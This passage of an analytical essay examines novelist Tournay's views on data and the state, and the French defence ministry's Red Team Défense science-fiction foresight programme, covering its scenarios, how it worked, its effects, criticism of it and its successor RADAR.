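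She is more convincing about present habits. She says people understand that streaming platforms have detailed data on their tastes, but do not feel violated when they choose a series. They also let Uber locate them more readily than they would let the state. Tournay thinks this difference has no real objective basis and persists because people historically associate authoritarian rule with the state. Her literary reference is William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), a founding work of cyberpunk, in which a transnational network fed with data from huge corporations undermines nation states. She thinks people are not yet alert to world politics without states.

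Besides the history, there is a practical reason for the difference. Uber cannot arrest people as the state can, and a passenger can delete the app. This reason is weaker when a company passes its data to the police or when people can no longer manage without its service. Both are true of the society in the novel, where public authority works through the digital giants, so someone who distrusts the state would have good reason to distrust the e-Guthrie.

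### Her views on artificial intelligence outside the novel

The interview is also Tournay's main non-fiction statement on artificial intelligence in recent years, as a limited search found no others from 2023 to 2026. She took part in a Luma symposium on science fiction in October 2024, but the title of Luma's later video interview with her refers to the future of social media.

Her one prediction about real algorithms is that they will change the notion of "sensitive data", and perhaps make it disappear, because they can assemble information from scattered and apparently unrelated data. The premise is sound, but it could lead lawmakers to widen the category instead. If a shopping list can reveal an illness, they have a reason to protect shopping lists as well as medical files.

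Tournay also cites her late colleague Nicolas Nova, who saw the digital world as a mythology in the making. People no longer see fairy-tale creatures in forests and lakes, and he thought computers and phones with artificial intelligence had taken their place. This fits her belief that voters choose leaders who seem to embody the country, guided more by myths and symbols than by rational choice.

For Tournay, the political question is what a society must preserve at all costs, however much technology it uses, so that citizens still feel part of a common humanity and want to share a future. She does not answer it in the interview, but her characters' experience rules out two easy answers. Good health does not hold the connected society together once the network fails, and Olympe does not become free by giving up the network. Tournay returned to the failure of digital infrastructure with the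 Red Team Défense, whose writers had to test their scenarios on soldiers.

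## The Red Team Défense: selection, working method and results

In the Red Team Défense, about ten authors and illustrators imagined threats France could face between 2030 and 2060. The Defence Innovation Agency (AID), part of the French Ministry of Armed Forces, oversaw them together with the armed forces staff, the procurement directorate (DGA) and the ministry's directorate for international relations and strategy.

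The ministry looks so far ahead because its equipment lasts so long. In *La Red Team Défense*, Roussié, Denis-Rémis and Colas (2022), who helped to run the programme, give the example of a nuclear missile submarine. It takes more than twenty years to develop and then patrols for about thirty, so one conceived in 2022 will have to operate in the conflicts of the 2070s. The three concede that most military forecasts have failed. They wanted fiction to widen the range of futures that officers consider rather than reduce the uncertainty about which one will happen.

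### From the advertisement to the team

The AID and its partners decided on the programme in the summer of 2019. They first planned a cell of four or five writers, whose hypotheses would be "likely to upset the capability plan", according to Euronews' *French army turns to science fiction writers to imagine future threats* (2019). The agency then invited organisations to bid for the contract to run the team, in a call that the defence website Theatrum Belli reprinted as *Lancement de l'appel public à la concurrence*. Science fiction authors and scriptwriters could apply with a CV and letter until 15 February 2020. Tournay applied after seeing an advertisement. Université PSL won the contract, and recruited and coordinated the team.

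More than 600 people reportedly applied for ten places. Emmanuel Chiva, then director of the AID, told members of parliament in October 2021 that the call drew 1,200 replies, of which 600 were usable (Assemblée nationale, *Mission d'information de la conférence des présidents sur la résilience nationale*, 2021). He regarded the unsuccessful candidates as a reserve, because the agency could change authors between seasons.

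The group that wrote the first full season included Tournay, the crime novelist DOA, the space opera authors Laurent Genefort and Romain Lucazeau, and the comic book artist François Schuiten, according to Université PSL's *Red Team Defense*. Some members preferred to stay anonymous to avoid criticism for working closely with the defence establishment.

The team presented its first work, a demonstration the organisers called season 0, online on 4 December 2020. Season 1 followed in July 2021. The last two scenarios came out at an evening event at the Banque de France on 29 June 2023, according to the Ministère des Armées' *Menaces du futur* (2023).

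| Season | Public scenarios | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "P-Nation"; "Barbary Pirates 3.0" | climate migration and piracy |
| 1 | "Chronicle of a Cultural Death Foretold"; "The Sublime Porte Reopens" | the loss of a shared reality; very fast missiles |
| 2 | "After the Carbon Night"; "An Ecosystem War" | scarce energy; living things as weapons |
| 3 | "The Rush to Space"; "Facing the Hydra" | conflict in space; implants that supply military skills |

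Official counts of the seasons differ. The ministry's later announcements refer to four seasons, while the AID counts three. The AID leaves out season 0 but includes that season's two stories in its total of eight scenarios. There were also classified scenarios, whose number is not public.

### From a question to a scenario

At the start of each season, the Red Team proposed four themes, and the armed forces and the two directorates picked two. For season 1 they chose massive asymmetry (conflict between very unequal opponents) and a world of decoys.

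The authors then asked "what if" questions. Tournay gives two examples in her interview with Chaudet: what if all digital infrastructure collapsed, as it does in her novel, and what if everyone could alter their perception of reality at will? She calls this a discipline of questioning, as distinct from extending present trends into the future. The authors brainstormed, sketched several scenarios and the worlds around them, and tried them out on soldiers. Tournay found this very different from writing a novel alone. She recalls cycles of about six months, although PSL says the season 2 scripts took more than a year's work.

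PSL supplied researchers, known in the programme as the Purple Team, to inform the authors and check that the stories were scientifically coherent. The ministry took the authors to visit military units so they could learn what soldiers go through in the field. Tournay considers these visits essential for writing stories rather than reports, because a story has to include motives, emotions and physical limits. She calls this making bodies speak, a phrase she also uses for her novel.

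Designers helped the writers turn important moments into short videos, illustrations and 3D objects. Tournay says this forced the writers to deal with images, and Roussié and colleagues think such objects make officers more willing to take a scenario seriously.

The Blue Team, a group of military and ministry staff, received the finished scenario and worked out possible responses with the general staff and the DGA specialists who plan future equipment. The authors did not see its conclusions, and Chiva told members of parliament that he could not describe the responses to season 1 because they were classified.

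The advantage of this separation is that an author who doesn't know what the ministry can afford, or what it has already decided, is less likely to write a threat that fits its plans. But it also meant the authors never learned which of their ideas were useful, so Tournay can describe how the team worked but not how much difference it made.

The authors were also less free than the organisers sometimes suggest. Roussié and colleagues write that the authors had carte blanche. Chiva said that the Blue Team neither controlled nor censored them, but that it steered them towards subjects of interest and kept their ideas grounded in reality. The ministry also chose the themes, and the minister decided whether to declassify a secret scenario. The authors had more chance to surprise the ministry about how a threat might develop than about which threats deserved attention.

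### "Chronicle of a Cultural Death Foretold"

*Chronique d'une mort culturelle annoncée*, the published season 1 scenarios, lists Tournay first among its authors, who include Genefort and Lucazeau. PSL credits the whole group with both stories, so the order of names doesn't show who wrote what.

The story starts from the second of her "what if" questions. People live in "safe spheres", bubbles of augmented reality (digital images and information laid over what a person sees) that fit their interests, beliefs or identity. The community in each sphere decides what its members perceive. By 2040, 90% of Europeans live in a sphere and no longer share the same world. In a place called Big City, the government is losing its authority to the spheres, and the population is splitting into hostile groups.

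A once-in-a-century flood devastates the city. In 2045, the city faces the threat of a bioterrorist attack. The spheres start a "cognitive war", spreading garbled information and destroying one another's reputations. Residents no longer agree on the nature of the emergency they all need to respond to.

The European Union then orders an evacuation, and the French military carries it out as the Omanyd campaign. The soldiers have little reliable information. Some of the people they came to rescue defy them, and people at home protest against bringing back civilians who may be infected. The army has to get the evacuees out while persuading the public that it has a right to be there.

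In one of the videos, a soldier back from the mission describes a field of vision so full of information that dead bodies appear in it beside advertisements for a holiday paradise. The visits to military units were meant to help produce scenes like this. The video gives officers a more specific situation to plan for than a general warning that augmented reality might overload soldiers, and it includes the question of who controls what a soldier sees.

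The evacuation goes fairly quickly, but the biological emergency remains unresolved, and the former authorities ask the French military to help them "secure the real world" by reducing the spheres' influence on local communities. Disabling the most virulent spheres takes several years.

Much of this is an extreme version of the disinformation that Tournay had already blamed for distrust of science. At Chiva's parliamentary hearing, the rapporteur, Thomas Gassilloud, asked whether the scenario could help the commission on disinformation led by Gérald Bronner, the sociologist from whom Tournay took the term "precautionary populism". Chiva hoped so, and added that the manipulation of information worried him more than conventional high-intensity war, partly because artificial intelligence can show events that never happened.

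### Plausible futures without prediction

Tournay insists that the team did not make predictions. She gives the example of "P-Nation", the scenario that introduced the programme. Ecological disasters in the 2030s displace millions of people. Governments implant chips in their citizens to keep control, and people who refuse the chip join the refugees. Countries push them back to sea, where they build floating shanty towns that grow into the first nation without territory. The nation survives by raiding the coasts for resources, attacking industrial sites and practising cyberpiracy.

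PSL found specialists in the history of piracy, small nuclear reactors and fish farming to help the authors work out how such a nation would feed itself and produce energy. Tournay says nobody can claim that these pirates will exist, but that nothing in science rules out mass chipping. The team tried to stay inside a "cone" of scientific plausibility, often at its edge.

She gives two reasons for using fiction in foresight. The first is that the world is now so interconnected that a small disturbance can destabilise it irreversibly. Scientific foresight therefore covers only short periods, and fiction can explore what lies beyond them. The second is that an author can change one rule and keep everything else coherent. If light travelled more slowly than sound, for instance, people would hear words before they saw the speaker's lips move. Working through such a change can reveal forms of society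 that nobody would find by extending a trend.

The first reason is weaker than it looks, because if small disturbances make the distant future unpredictable, novelists can't predict it either. Fiction can describe 2060 only because it doesn't have to be accurate. Tournay would probably accept this, since she says that novelists are not Nostradamus and that their stories show the social depth of futures for which researchers have no data.

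The second reason is more persuasive, because a story can expose an assumption even if its future never arrives. Evacuation plans usually assume that rescuers and residents can agree on where the danger is. "Chronicle" drops that assumption. Even if nobody ever builds a safe sphere, an officer can usefully ask today what would happen if half a city believed a false rumour about the evacuation buses.

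But the ministry can't use this to decide how much to spend. Very many futures are scientifically possible, and a planner with a limited budget needs at least a rough idea of which are likely. Roussié and colleagues treat plausibility mainly as a condition for a good discussion, since officers who find a story absurd will argue only about that. This is sensible, but a story can be plausible enough to discuss and still be very unlikely. The organisers present the programme as a complement to conventional foresight, and it needs to be one because the probabilities have to come from elsewhere.

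Michaud (2025), in *The French army's Red Team program*, describes the stories as "dysperformative", meaning they are supposed to help prevent the futures they describe by making soldiers react in time. He questions whether an organisation that aims at efficiency should base strategy on such a paradoxical genre. His concept also makes the programme hard to evaluate. If no pirate nation ever appears, this could be because the ministry acted on the warning or because none would have appeared anyway.

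### What did the programme change?

The Red Team had a budget of more than 2 million euros, according to *Imaginer au-delà de l'imaginaire* (Fayet and Férey, 2023), a study for the French think tank Ifri. That is a small sum for the AID, whose yearly budget Chiva expected to reach 1 billion euros in 2022. A single useful change to a major weapon system could justify the cost.

One officer has claimed that the team's work changed the close protection of an aircraft carrier. Because of secrecy, outsiders cannot confirm this, find out what the change was, or tell whether the navy would have made it anyway. Chiva said in 2021 that the AID was funding a study of a threat from a classified scenario. His statement is better evidence, because he was the official responsible and was speaking to parliament, but it shows only that a scenario led to a study.

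There is also little public evidence of research resulting from the programme. The Agence de l'innovation de défense's *Bilan d'activités 2023* reports that the agency funded four doctoral theses in 2023 under a scheme for risky ideas. Candidates could choose their own subject within the ministry's priorities or one linked to a Red Team scenario, so it is unclear how many of the four theses, if any, came from the programme.

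Chiva also remarked that the Covid crisis resembled one of the team's scenarios. The scenario was not a successful forecast, because the virus was already spreading when the call for authors closed in February 2020, and the team presented nothing until December. Chiva said later in the hearing that the Red Team had no part in the response to the pandemic.

There is better evidence that the programme changed how some officials think. Fayet and Férey, researchers independent of the programme, interviewed people inside the ministry. They report that foresight specialists there widely credited it with making senior staff more open-minded and drawing attention to neglected subjects, such as the environment and cognitive warfare. They also found that the scenarios had not yet spread through the ministry as a whole.

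Some of the people Fayet and Férey interviewed thought 2040 to 2060 too distant, and could not see what steps would lead there from the present. Fayet and Férey think this reveals a gap in French foresight at a range of ten to fifteen years, rather than a fault in the Red Team, which never meant to describe those steps. Chiva answered that the ministry worked backwards from 2060 to ask which projects to launch for 2030. This is reasonable for long projects such as submarines, but less so if the officers who have to do the work cannot see how it connects to 2060.

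Their other objection is that the public scenarios don't name real adversaries. In "The Sublime Porte Reopens", a nationalist junta in Troy threatens the Ionians and Thracians, who rearm with help from Carthage. Both sides build "hyperfortresses" against very fast missiles, and the war reaches a stalemate. The invented names avoid a diplomatic incident, but they make it hard for officers to apply what they know about a real rival's weapons and habits. The classified scenarios may be more specific.

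Fayet and Férey also report that some specialists found the programme's name confusing. In the United States, a red team challenges an organisation's own plans and habits of thought, and a separate "red cell" plays the enemy, whereas the French programme used the term for stories about wars decades away. Its creators replied that they wanted to broaden the concept, and that fiction makes it easier for people to imagine themselves in a situation and question how they think.

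### Foresight or publicity for the army?

According to Fayet and Férey, the programme was also a marketing tool for the ministry. The first book of scenarios sold 27,000 copies, according to Université PSL's *Imagining the wars of tomorrow*, and Tournay co-wrote the second. In Université PSL's *Red Team Defense announces Season 2 scenarios*, Chiva insisted that the project was "not a gimmick". He had also told members of parliament that publicity was part of the work, and that the authors' contract allowed for films and comics. These statements are compatible, since a project can inform planners and also improve the army's image.

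In *Deciphering the militarizing effect of military practices of threat forecasting*, the political scientist Eric Sangar (2025) argues that the Red Team Défense promotes "exceptionalist militarism", in which armed forces justify an extraordinary expansion of their influence by presenting themselves as the only ones able to meet an existential threat. His main example is "Chronicle", in which civilian institutions fail and the army steps in as the last source of stability and restores a single reality.

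Sangar thinks that, given recent tensions in France, stories about helpless civilians and capable soldiers can do harm. In 2017 General Pierre de Villiers resigned after a public dispute with President Macron over the defence budget, and in 2021 retired generals published an open letter warning of the country's collapse.

His summary of "Chronicle" overstates the army's role a little. In PSL's synopsis, the European Union orders the evacuation, and the army later assists the former authorities instead of replacing them. The other scenarios don't all flatter the army either. In "After the Carbon Night", soldiers trying to rescue a group of scientists may run out of energy before the monsoon. Stories written for an army will also naturally be about soldiers, whatever their author thinks of civilians.

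The end of "Chronicle" is harder to defend. Soldiers spend years disabling communities, some of them religious, that people joined by choice, and the synopsis mentions no court or parliament that decides which communities are dangerous. Tournay has warned that a society organised around science would become totalitarian, and the same worry applies to an army that enforces one version of reality. The scenario could be a useful warning if the Blue Team treated the last phase as a danger to avoid, but Sangar would be right to worry if the team treated it as a mission to prepare for. The Blue Team's conclusions are secret, so outsiders cannot tell which reading it chose.

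Sangar's claim about the public is less well supported. He cites the book's sales and favourable coverage in the French media, which show that the scenarios reached people but not that readers became more willing to give the army political power. Some may have finished "Chronicle" more afraid of that than before.

### After 2023

The Ministère des Armées described 2023 as the end of the programme's "exploratory phase" in *DrOID 2023*, its annual guide to defence innovation. Chiva, who by then headed the DGA, started a successor called RADAR. It opened on 7 November 2024 with a day of talks and workshops in Paris on a crisis scenario, "France Fiction 2034". The ministry's *Anticipation stratégique* (2024) had announced "France Fiction 2034" as a continuation of the Red Team's work. More than 800 people took part, according to the venue's owner in Radio France's *Ministry of the Armed Forces*.

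RADAR differs from the Red Team on two points that had drawn criticism. It looks about ten years ahead instead of up to forty, and it involves officers, company managers and other decision-makers from the start, alongside authors and illustrators. Involving them early may help with the problem that few people in the ministry used the scenarios. In one exercise, RADAR's members worked out what would follow if a bacterium destroyed the world's plastic, according to the Agence de l'innovation de défense's *Bilan d'activités 2024*. The group's first book, *Menaces 2035* (2025), combines fiction with scientific articles and interviews.

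The Red Team's status is not entirely clear. The AID calls RADAR its heir, but *Strategic agility*, written by Chaker and Langlois-Berthelot after October 2025, describes the two as parallel programmes, in which the Red Team imagines disruptions and RADAR looks for early signs of them. Chaker is a senior DGA official, so this description may reflect a plan to keep the method in use. *Strategic agility* also says that the ecology ministry wants a "Green Team" on the same model.

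There is no public sign that Tournay joined RADAR. The ministry's announcement does not name her, and the catalogue entry for *Menaces 2035* lists only a collective author. In 2025, she described the Red Team to Chaudet as work that had ended in the summer of 2023, and did not mention a successor.
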